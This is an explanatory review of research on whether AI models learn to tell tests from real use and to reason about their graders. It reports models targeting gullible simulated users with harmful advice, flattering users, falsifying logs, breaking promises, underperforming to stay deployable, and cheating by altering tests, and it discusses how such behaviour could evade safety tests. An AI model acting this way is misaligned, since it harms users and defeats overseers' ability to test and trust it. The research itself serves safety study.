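A model's behaviour in deployment can still affect its training, or its successors' training, if developers train on users' ratings. The rated conversations then become training episodes, with the users as additional graders. A model would gain from recognising real users if they rewarded something that the other graders did not, such as flattery. But ratings depend on what users notice, so a hidden flaw in a program might earn the same rating as careful work, and the conditional policy would still lose no reward by leaving such flaws.

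Developers can also turn failures in deployment into new training tasks or tests. This penalises misbehaviour only after somebody notices and reports it, and a model might learn only that the reported situations are now graded. Barzdukas and colleagues describe a policy of behaving well on any task dated before the end of training and badly on later ones. Each new round of training could move the policy's cutoff date and leave the rest unchanged. The researchers reproduced this pattern in a small model, using year labels. Frequent retraining would shorten the period in which such a policy could do harm, but might not eliminate the policy.

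Developers also select among models when they choose which version to release, and here whole models compete, as lineages do. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model. Sixty misbehave openly, 35 behave well everywhere, and 5 behave well only when they detect a test. If the tests catch all the open misbehaviour, 40 versions pass. Testing raises the share of consistently good versions from 35% to 87.5%, but it also raises the share of test-detecting versions from 5% to 12.5%. A version that would misbehave when untested can be released only if it detects the test.

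The effect is stronger if developers keep adjusting the training until a model passes their tests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* warns that developers may then be training on something so close to the tests that the model learns to behave well in tests specifically, or gets better at recognising them.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. In the discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post about an experimental OpenAI model, one participant worries that companies optimise against their tests without making them a training objective, by repeatedly changing the training by hand until the model mentions less often that it is being tested. Another replies that training can remove misbehaviour mostly for the right reasons, and expects developers to get better at addressing the cause. The first answers that a partial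 fix is still a problem because the remaining misbehaviour is harder to detect. Both agree that some of the effect can be superficial, and they differ mainly on how much.

A model may become good at detecting deployment as a by-product of other learning. Pretraining teaches it to recognise different kinds of text. An agent that manages software may also need to know whether a command will affect a test copy or a live system, and many of the same cues would distinguish a test from real use. This skill makes a conditional policy easier to carry out but doesn't by itself make the policy more rewarding.

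### Selection and starting tendencies

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, combines these direct and indirect pressures in one framework. It represents the consequences of a model's actions as a causal diagram. In the simplest version, for a coding model, actions affect how many tests the code passes and how another model scores it. Those two results determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns of thought influence the model's behaviour in deployment. A pattern's fitness is how much the actions it produces cause it to keep that influence.

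A motive's fitness can depend on how the model pursues it, because training generally favours motives whose pursuit also produces the things that lead to reward. Suppose a model wanted a high number in the file that records its rewards. If it edited the file without changing the reward used in training, training wouldn't strengthen the motive. But if passing more tests were the easiest way to raise the number, the reward would rise too, and training would strengthen the motive.

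Motives that do equally well in training differ in how much they rely on detecting deployment. A model that behaves well only to gain power later has to distinguish real opportunities from traps, because one mistake could expose it. A model that seeks reward needs a good idea of what the grader rewards, but it doesn't need to know whether it is in training or deployment. A model with a collection of narrow habits needs only local cues, such as a faulty test it can exploit.

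Mallen and Shlegeris also describe an *honest test*, in which developers inspect a model before release by openly and credibly offering it high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker would accept, even though developers would then try to remove that tendency. An *influence-seeker*, which aims to keep affecting the model's behaviour in deployment, would refuse the reward to avoid detection. Pure reward-seeking is therefore no longer among the fittest motives once developers run such tests.

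Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) concludes that if developers keep removing the reward-seekers they can see, they may be left with influence-seekers or with models that have learned not to believe honest tests. Developers can avoid this by not optimising against their warning signs, but they will then keep finding misaligned models if training keeps producing them. A company in a race would have to release a model it knew was misaligned, train against the warning signs, or fall behind. It is also uncertain whether developers can make a test credible enough to tempt a reward-seeker, since the model might expect them to interrupt it and take the reward away.

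Fitness alone doesn't say which of several equally fit motives a model will have. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term *implicit prior* for everything else that makes a motive more or less likely, and several of these influences pull in different directions:

- A single goal that works in every context may be simpler to represent than many separate habits. This favours reward-seekers and models with long-term goals.
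- There are many possible long-term goals that would lead a model to behave well in training, but few versions of reward-seeking. This favours long-term goals.
- Working out that reward serves a distant goal takes extra reasoning. Seeking reward directly is quicker, and a ready-made habit is quicker still.
- If a model never has occasion in training to act against reward, whatever would make it do so in other circumstances may fade from disuse. A model that sought reward for the sake of a distant goal could then become one that simply seeks reward.
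- Developers can describe the motives they want prominently in the training text, which could make those motives more likely from the start.

Nobody has measured the relative strength of these influences, and readers of the essay disputed some of them. One replied that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals a neural network tends to learn. Training doesn't choose goals at random, though there may be many more ways to have a long-term one. Another reader argued that if slowness lowers the reward, the influence of speed is ordinary selection. Someone agreed about penalties on long answers but pointed out that a network's fixed number of layers also limits how many reasoning steps fit into a single pass, whatever the reward.

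Oliver Habryka raised a more basic objection. He wrote that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. People think about what they want, argue with each other and sometimes change their minds, so they don't simply keep the drives that evolution gave them. An AI model that did the same during a long deployment could develop motives that scored no better in training than any others, and the behavioral selection model doesn't predict which ones.

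Other readers asked what happens if a model keeps learning after release. The framework can handle this by predicting which patterns will have influence at a particular time and including whatever has affected them by then. But this removes the separation between training and deployment that the zero-payoff argument depends on. If developers trained on every deployment episode and scored them all correctly, there would be no unscored context for a conditional policy to exploit. In practice, they score only some behaviour, and they sometimes score it incorrectly.

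One reader questioned whether classifying motives is the most useful place to start, since any of these motives could lead to good or bad behaviour in deployment. The reader suggested that people really want a model that acts consistently in training and deployment. This framing helps with the question of sensing because researchers can test for consistency without first settling what the model wants, though the motive still matters in situations that nobody has tested.

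### When reading the grader becomes a general skill

Training can reward a model for working out what its grader will score highly without rewarding it for detecting deployment. This may explain why the model in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* seemed to be reasoning about the grader or the reward in almost all cases. The researchers had at first assumed that it was trying to work out whether a scenario was real.

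*Physics of RL*, a March 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a mathematical account of how such reasoning could spread. The author defines a reward-seeker as a model that, in many kinds of task, habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts accordingly. A model could instead learn separately what works in each task. At the extreme, it could memorise the best action for every training environment without having any concept of reward.

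For each environment, the essay divides attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If *p* is the share that do, the average reward is

*p* × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − *p*) × (local skill),

where each skill is the average reward that attempts of that kind earn. Training raises *p* while reward-seeking skill is higher than local skill. It also improves both skills, each in proportion to how often the model uses it, and both can eventually reach a perfect score.

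Reward-seeking is rare at the start of training, so local skill gets nearly all the practice. If local skill approaches a perfect score soon enough, reward-seeking has no further advantage and stays rare. Reward-seeking wins out if its initial advantage is large enough and local skill improves slowly. It can also win out with no initial advantage if it improves fast enough with practice to overtake local skill.

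Adding environments can help the habit of reasoning about reward win this race, because what a model learns in one environment can carry over to others. Suppose half of each gain in the habit transfers to every other environment. With 101 similar environments, training then strengthens the habit 51 times as fast as it would with one (1 + 100 × ½). A local skill that doesn't transfer improves no faster than before. With enough environments, the habit can therefore outpace local skills in all of them, even if it would have developed too slowly to do so in any single environment alone.

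In the essay, the *critical diversity* is the number of environments needed for this. It is higher when the habit is rarer at the start, and the relation is nearly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. The same pattern appears in simulations where skills transfer more easily between similar environments. These simulations assume that reasoning about reward is an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skill.

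Variety also made sensing more valuable to Kussell and Leibler's microbes, but because the microbes that switched at random had more possible changes to prepare for, not because the ones that sensed got more practice.

*Physics of RL* describes its assumptions as possibly unrealistic. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, adds up transfers between environments, and assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. Most real reward-seeking would surely use ordinary skills, since a model that has worked out what a grader wants still has to write the code. The essay notes that including this would make reward-seeking easier to learn. It proposes testing the theory by training small models in which researchers can set or measure the advantage, the learning speed and the transfer.

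Replies to the essay raise a different problem, which is that its argument ignores how much of a model's limited capacity each kind of skill takes up. If reasoning about reward depends heavily on local skill and adds little to it, a model might do better to use that capacity to improve the local skill. But if one general skill could replace thousands of local ones, accounting for capacity would favour the general skill even more. The effect therefore depends on how much of the local skill the general one can replace, which nobody has measured.

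Another reply is that arithmetic also transfers between many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so diverse training should favour general abilities of all kinds. The theory predicts reward-seeking in particular only if reasoning about the grader earns more reward than reasoning about the task. In the two-grader example it does, because the lenient grader overrates the shortcut. If every grader rewarded exactly what developers wanted, a model that tried to do the task well could earn as much.

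Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that while a grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that wants to please the grader behaves exactly like one that wants to do what developers intend, so developers struggle to tell them apart. They separated the two by changing models' beliefs about what the grader rewards, and found that sensitivity to the grader tended to rise over one OpenAI training run.

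It is still unclear how a model that habitually works out what graders want would act with no grader present. It may act as though it were still in training, and Redwood Research adds that developers might remove the uncertainty by training it throughout deployment. Some evidence comes from a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on many real examples of cheating for reward. Bronson Schoen quotes the company's finding that this model sought reward even when doing so was harmful, but appeared to behave well when nothing suggested it was being graded.

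## What have training experiments found?

Researchers can test the two-context formula by giving a model a cue during training, rewarding it for using the cue, and observing what it learns. They can also study a commercial training run that wasn't designed as an experiment, which is more realistic but makes causes harder to identify.

### When reward depends on who is asking

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to please simulated users. In one of their four settings, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, about problems such as gambling or smoking. Most users rated sound advice more highly, but some, whom the researchers call "gameable", favored replies that encouraged the harmful habit. The model also received notes about each user, like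 those a chatbot's memory feature might keep. The notes on gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down", and the training algorithm made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. No two conversations began the same way, so the model could not just memorise what each user liked.

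When all the users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits within a few rounds, although earlier safety training had taught it not to. Even when the researchers reduced the share of gameable users to 2%, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to almost everybody else. The team's post about the work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, adds that the rate of harmful replies to gameable users hardly depended on how many there were.

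Under the two-context formula, recognising such a rare group adds very little to the average reward. If encouragement earned 3 points more than good advice from each gameable user, recognising them would add only 0.06 points per conversation. But a model that can tell the two groups apart can encourage gameable users without losing reward from other users, so even a small gain can shape its behaviour. According to the post, the number of examples matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if the city doesn't take up 5% of its training text. The training method used only the best- and worst-rated conversations, which may also have given gameable users more influence than their 2% share suggests.

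Williams and colleagues also varied the cue, with half the users gameable:

| What distinguished gameable users | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Notes suggesting they were gullible | To encourage them selectively |
| No notes, but a fairly clear opening message | The same, but faster |
| No notes, and an opening message that gave little away | Struggled with one reply per conversation, but not with two |
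| Only what they said after the opening message | Harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |
| Notes suggesting a favourite colour, red instead of blue | To encourage them selectively, faster than with the notes on gullibility |

The colour result shows that a cue can work without a natural connection to the context, as long as the two are statistically related. The researchers suggest that the notes on gullibility slowed learning by making the model more careful at first. When only later messages could reveal the user's type, the model often guessed wrong, and the researchers expect its error rates to depend on how common gameable users are. The formula predicts the same, since encouraging a user of uncertain type would be riskier if gameable users were rarer.

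Standard tests for flattery and toxic language missed the problem. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model, probably because the tests contained no sign of a gameable user. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved some test scores but hardly reduced the harmful replies. All the users were simulated, so the experiment shows what a model would learn from such ratings, but not how many real people would give them.

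Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, later reproduced this targeting and also examined what happens without a clear cue. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some of the simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of these users from none to half. They tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

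When the training conversations stated each user's goal, the model learned to respond differently depending on that goal. It sided with at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. When posters stated other goals, it sided with those at fault less often than the original model did.

When the goal was hidden, the model became more lenient with everyone. The original model sided with 34% of at-fault posters, and this rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers. It did not rise when there were no validation-seekers. Asking for honesty helped little, since in the runs where a quarter or half of the users wanted validation, the rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked for it and by 13 for those who made no request. The model still distinguished at-fault posters from blameless ones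 as well as before, but it sided with both more often.

A user's opening message predicted the hidden goal with only about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Under average reward, a cue this weak may have no value, in which case the best a model can do is fit one policy to the whole mix of users. But Zhang and colleagues also report that the model seldom challenged users during training. It therefore had few chances to learn that some users would have welcomed a challenge, and this alone could have kept it from treating them differently.

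It is also unclear how easily models learn arbitrary cues. In one run, Zhang and colleagues marked each user's type with a meaningless tag. The model did not learn to target validation-seekers, although the Llama model had learned to use favourite colours. They consider the question open because the model in the tag run had settled into a different way of earning reward.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used an even simpler payoff. They rewarded a model for breaking one of its rules when the prompt contained a certain cue, and penalised it for doing so otherwise. Within 60 training steps, rule-breaking rose from 8% to 82% on prompts with the cue and barely changed on prompts without it. Models first trained to follow the rule learned more slowly, but reached about the same rate after 120 steps.

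### What changed during the training of o3

The researchers chose the payoffs in these experiments, so the results don't show how often similar payoffs occur in ordinary training. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined part of the ordinary training of o3, a model that writes out its reasoning (its *chain of thought*) before it answers. They studied a period of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. They tested several *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training.

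The training included no alignment tasks, which check whether a model will lie, cheat or resist control. But when the researchers tested the checkpoints on such tasks, the share of responses in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering skill.

A broader kind of reasoning, which the researchers call *metagaming*, became more common on both sorts of test. It is reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen that goes beyond the task description. In one test, the model had to fix some software but could not do so honestly, and it considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its code. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test about falsifying logs, metagaming became steadily more common while the chains of thought stayed about the same length.

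The model's ability to recognise tests does not seem to have improved much either. When the researchers showed it transcripts and asked whether they came from tests or real use, later checkpoints did not do significantly better than earlier ones. Training apparently made the model more inclined to use an ability it already had, as we would expect if pretraining supplies most of that ability and reinforcement learning only connects it to behaviour.

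One comparison tested whether incentives affect how much a model reasons about being evaluated. In one version of a question-and-answer test, the model learned that the company would not deploy it if it scored above a certain threshold; in the other, scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment. The model was told in both versions that it was being evaluated. During training, its reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, where it had a reason to underperform.

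This resembles the theory's prediction that a cue is valuable only when the best behaviour depends on it. But the capability training presumably never rewarded the model for protecting its deployment, so direct reward probably isn't the cause. The second version also gave the model less to think about, because trying its best would satisfy both the developers and any wish to be deployed.

Sensing requires a change in behaviour, so writing about a test is not enough. In one test, the model had to give a safety board a copy of its private survey answers, and could change them to look less power-seeking. It reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Earlier work, however, found that recognising an alignment test did affect how often the released o3 misbehaved.

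Schoen and Nitishinskaya also altered the model's internal activity to try to make it act as though it were in a test or in real use. The effects were inconsistent, and in some tests altering the activity in either direction eliminated misaligned actions. They take this as evidence that the model does not mainly rely on the distinction between testing and deployment. Its behaviour may depend more on what the grader rewards or whether anyone is checking.

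OpenAI later gave the model safety training. The table compares the last checkpoint before it with the version that the company released.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Underperforming to avoid consequences | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

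The large drop in the log test is hard to interpret. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on ways to tell these apart.

Metagaming is rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use. The samples are more recent than the o3 experiment and probably involve newer models, so we can't tell from them whether o3's rate changed after release.

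Critics have questioned whether metagaming is a meaningful category. They argue that a model sees only text, and that any capable model will consider who wrote the text and why. The boundary between the task and what lies outside it may exist only in the test writer's mind, so they consider it unfair to treat a model's reasoning as suspicious just because the model notices that a scenario is artificial. Defenders accept that the concept is loose but point to clearer cases, such as a model that works on an ordinary engineering problem and decides not to cheat because a monitor might catch it.

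The criticism affects the percentages more than the trend. Another language model judged whether each chain of thought contained metagaming, and a stricter definition would have lowered the counts for all checkpoints. However, the model being trained increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this. A judge that missed such terms could have underestimated the increase.

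### Does behaviour follow beliefs about the grader?

A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, or write about the grader but act for another reason. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed and measured how the models' behaviour changed.

They began with choices of programming style that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. For each belief they wanted to instil, they generated about 4,600 documents, including news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, and trained the model to predict the text. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred comprehensions and that users preferred loops. Another copy learned the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*,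 their summary of the work, define the result as the *grader gap*:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users', and a negative gap means the opposite. The two sets of preferences have to conflict because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties shared it. A model that followed users' preferences might then have written comprehensions because it had inferred that users liked them too.

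The researchers compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law with one another, for three choices of style at four checkpoints from o3's capability training. On average across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three grew during training, while the gaps among those three changed much less. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but smaller and less consistent on some others. The researchers found that neither better absorption of the documents nor longer reasoning, which could lead later checkpoints to recall the documents more often, adequately explained the increase.

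The next experiments tested honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
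|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the researchers added any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. It may therefore already have been acting as though finishing was rewarded. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either set of documents was added, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. In the test about falsifying logs, the difference was also small early in training and large later.

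The larger difference late in training would correspond to a larger *b* in the reaction norm that Botero and colleagues used, where *b* is the weight given to the cue. Here the cue is a belief about the grader. This difference is stronger evidence of sensing than the counts of metagaming, because the researchers changed the cue themselves and saw the behaviour change.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to favour the grader, one the users and one the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party in all three. But on three other tests, the version trained to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that version and to the original model's tendency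 to favour the grader.

A further check used two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning and that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by changing the tests. If cheating for reward makes a model more sensitive to the grader, both should have had larger grader gaps than the original models. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers already had the independent impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly.

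The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks and before any safety training. A result with no gap would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to refine their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. A small gap might mean a model doesn't follow the grader, or only that it failed to recall what it had learned.

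*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler experiment. The model is told to produce an odd or an even number, but a stray piece of data in the prompt suggests that the opposite choice will earn a reward. Across different wordings of the instructions, the late checkpoint of o3 followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released model.

During training, the model became more likely to follow hints about a "score" or a "grade". It ignored the hint when the attached number was called a "cost" or a "loss", where lower is better, so it was not simply copying whatever the stray data suggested. The late checkpoint even worked out and followed a hint written in a programming language that is notoriously hard to read.

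The model still sometimes followed the hint after the prompt warned that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In some of these cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

One reader argued that a model hiding a long-term goal would avoid such an obvious trick, so the behaviour suggests a model that simply wants reward on the current task. The post's author replied that a model with a long-term goal might reasonably expect no serious consequences, since developers seldom retrain a model heavily for such cheating. The experiment shows that the model became more responsive to apparent rewards, but not why it valued them.

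### Which predictions have these experiments tested?

The experiments with simulated users support the basic prediction that models learn to treat contexts differently when the reward differs between them and a cue distinguishes them. They also show that this can happen even when the rewarding context is rare. The evidence that models learn a more general habit of working out what a grader will reward is weaker, because it depends heavily on one training run. OpenAI reports that metagaming also increased in more recent runs, but has not published comparable measurements for those runs.

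The theory also predicts that if two policies earn the same reward in training, a model's starting tendencies can decide which one it learns. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues reported in *Training Natural Schemers* (October 2026) that oversight-dependent behaviour grew under a reward that did not favour it, mainly in models given particular traits beforehand.

None of these experiments tested the formula's numerical predictions. To test them, researchers would have to vary the cue's accuracy separately from the payoff for using it, much as Dunlap and Stephens set their two quantities separately for fruit flies. An experiment could look for a minimum useful accuracy, like the one in the example with strict and lenient graders, and check whether a model is less likely to learn the cue when a single policy does nearly as well in both contexts.

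The *critical diversity* in *Physics of RL* is also untested. OpenAI presumably trained o3 on many kinds of task, but nobody has published a comparison with an otherwise identical run on fewer kinds. Such a comparison would show whether variety itself makes a model reason more about its grader, or whether more training of any kind does the same.

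## How large can the payoff be?

The experiments with simulated users show that a model can learn to use a cue even when the cue adds very little to its average reward. The most a cue can add depends on the range of possible rewards and on how much the cue reveals about the context. If rewards lie between 0 and *R*, a cue that carries *I* nats of information raises the average reward by at most

*R* × √(*I*/2).

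*Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) gives this limit for prediction errors and credits it to a 2023 paper by Györfi and colleagues. The limit also applies to rewards, because we can treat a reward of *r* as an error of *R* − *r*. If the model already has other information about the context, *I* is only the information the cue adds.

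### Where the limit comes from

Suppose a model makes the best possible use of the cue, and we then scramble the cue by replacing it before each episode with one drawn at random from other episodes. The model responds to the scrambled cue as though it were real. Because the scrambled cue carries no information about the current episode, the model can't earn more on average than the best policy without a cue. The value of the cue is therefore at most the reward the model loses when we scramble it.

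Scrambling changes how often each context and cue occur together, but not how often each occurs overall. Some combinations become more common and others less common by the same total amount, *D*, which amounts to moving a share *D* of the episodes from one combination to another. Moving an episode lowers its payoff by at most *R*, so scrambling lowers the model's average payoff by at most *D* × *R*.

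The mutual information *I* is the KL divergence between the real combinations and the scrambled ones. By Pinsker's inequality, *D* is at most √(*I*/2), which gives the limit.

Suppose two contexts are equally common, the right behaviour earns *R* and the wrong one earns nothing. A model with no cue earns 0.5*R* on average, and a model with an 80% accurate cue earns 0.8*R*, so the cue is worth 0.30*R*. The cue carries 0.193 nats of information about the context, which limits its value to at most 0.31*R*.

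| Accuracy of the cue | Information (nats) | Exact gain | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.05*R* | 0.05*R* |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.10*R* | 0.10*R* |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.30*R* | 0.31*R* |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.40*R* | 0.43*R* |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.50*R* | 0.59*R* |

Under average reward, a cue's value falls more slowly than its information as the cue gets weaker. The 60% cue carries about a tenth as much information as the 80% cue but has a third of its value. A hundredth of the information still allows a tenth of the possible gain, and a cue that carried only a thousandth of a nat could add up to 0.022*R*. For a growing population with a shared cue, the gain can't exceed the information, so a hundredth of the information allows only a hundredth of the possible gain.

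The actual gain is often far below the limit, because the limit doesn't depend on the payoffs. In the example with strict and lenient graders, a perfect cue carries 0.33 nats, so the limit is 0.40, but the cue is worth only 0.03.

### Rare contexts

To see the effect of rarity, return to the two contexts A and B, where ε is the share of episodes in B. As before, *d*_A and *d*_B are the rewards that a model loses in each context by using the behaviour that suits the other. Suppose B is rare enough that a model with no cue does best to behave as suits A. The cue signals B in a fraction *s* of the episodes that really are in B (its hit rate), and in a fraction *f* of those in A (its false-alarm rate). A model that switches behaviour at each signal gains *d*_B from every hit and loses *d*_A from every false alarm. The value of the cue is therefore

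max(0, ε*sd*_B − (1 − ε)*fd*_A).

It can't be negative because the model could ignore the cue.

Suppose 2% of episodes are in B, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. Out of 1,000 episodes, 20 are in B, and the cue flags 16 of them. It also flags 196 of the 980 episodes in A, so only about one flag in 13 is right. Switching behaviour at each flag therefore gives a net benefit only if *d*_B is more than about 12 times *d*_A (196/16).

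The table gives this minimum ratio of *d*_B to *d*_A for two cues, both with a hit rate of 80%.

| Share of episodes in B | Most that a perfect cue can add | Minimum ratio with 20% false alarms | Minimum ratio with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5*R* | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.1*R* | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| 2% | 0.02*R* | 12 | 0.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.001*R* | 250 | 12 |

When B is rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the remaining cases. In the 2% example, detecting every episode in B would lower the minimum ratio only from 12 to 10, while halving the false alarms would lower it to 6.

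Even above the minimum ratio, the gain is small. It is largest when *d*_B is 49 times *d*_A, where a model with no cue would do equally well with either behaviour. There the cue adds at most ε(*s* − *f*)*R*, or 0.012*R*. (For two equally common contexts, the same expression gives the 0.30*R* found above.) A perfect cue to a 2% context can add at most 2% of the reward range, because it changes the reward in only 2% of episodes. The square-root limit is much less useful here, because such a cue carries 0.098 nats, which gives a limit of 0.22*R*.

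### Why a model can still learn from a small gain

The average reward spreads the gain over all episodes, but training adjusts the model using the reward from each attempt. A perfect cue that adds 0.02*R* on average may do so by adding *R* in 2% of episodes. A run of a million attempts would contain 20,000 such episodes. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to target gameable users when they made up just 2% of users.

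Some algorithms also enlarge small differences in reward. GRPO samples several attempts at each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half the attempts at one prompt earn 0.50 and half earn 0.52, while half the attempts at another earn 0 and half earn 1. After scaling, the better attempts score +1 and the worse ones −1 at both prompts, so a difference of 0.02 affects the model as strongly as a difference of 1.

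Scaling does not make rare prompts more common. It also does not help if every attempt at a prompt follows the same behaviour, because there is then no difference to enlarge.

Scaling within prompts can even discourage a model from following an unreliable cue that would raise its average reward. Suppose *d*_B is 25 times *d*_A in the example with 16 hits and 196 false alarms, and that reward depends only on which behaviour the model chooses. Without scaling, switching at each flag raises average reward, because the few large gains outweigh the many small losses. After scaling, each gain is the same size as each loss, so the false alarms outweigh the hits. Scaling therefore favours small payoffs that come with a clear cue, and makes large payoffs harder to learn if the cue is often wrong.

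### How well can models recognise a test?

The hit and false-alarm rates of real models are uncertain, but several studies have measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the first systematic measurement, which Needham and colleagues published in 2025. The 2025 study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

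Li and colleagues then tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the interaction served a real task or measured the model's performance, and counted the answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

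These figures depend partly on how researchers run the test. Every model that judged the transcripts found those written by Claude models more like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in scores on real transcripts. A set of questions that worked well for one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models recognise unprompted, since a model that fails when asked directly is unlikely to succeed without being asked. But that assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

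We can convert AUROC into the formula's terms if we assume that a model's scores for tests and for real use follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.89 then corresponds to being right about 81% of the time when the two contexts are equally common, and 0.76 corresponds to about 69%. So the best model in the study roughly matched the example's 80% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate.

On the same assumption, however, the best model could keep false alarms to 1% by responding only to its strongest signals, though it would then catch only 28% of the cases. For a 2% context, that would lower the minimum ratio of *d*_B to *d*_A from 12 to below 2. Sensing the context can therefore pay off despite fairly poor average accuracy, if some episodes are unmistakable.

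Li and colleagues compared tests with real use, but reward depends on differences between contexts within training. A model might find it easier or harder to tell one training grader from another than to tell a test from real use. The transcripts of real use in the study also came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic.

Other researchers look for recognition in the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave each of six open models 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two versions, then tested whether it could separate real user messages from questions in an honesty test. At each model's best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7.

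Heidari and colleagues also examined copies of two of the models from different stages of training. The distinction was already present after pretraining, became clearer when the developers trained the models on example answers, and changed little after that. This agrees with the earlier suggestion that pretraining supplies most of the sensor. However, real messages and test questions also differ in topic and style, so the researchers may have partly detected those differences.

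### Saying so and acting on it

Models' answers seldom mention that the model has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues had another model read the six models' answers to the honesty questions, and it found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The internal signal was not reliably strongest for the answers that did mention a test. The two measures shared less than 0.04 nats of information, about as much as a random direction in the model's activity would give.

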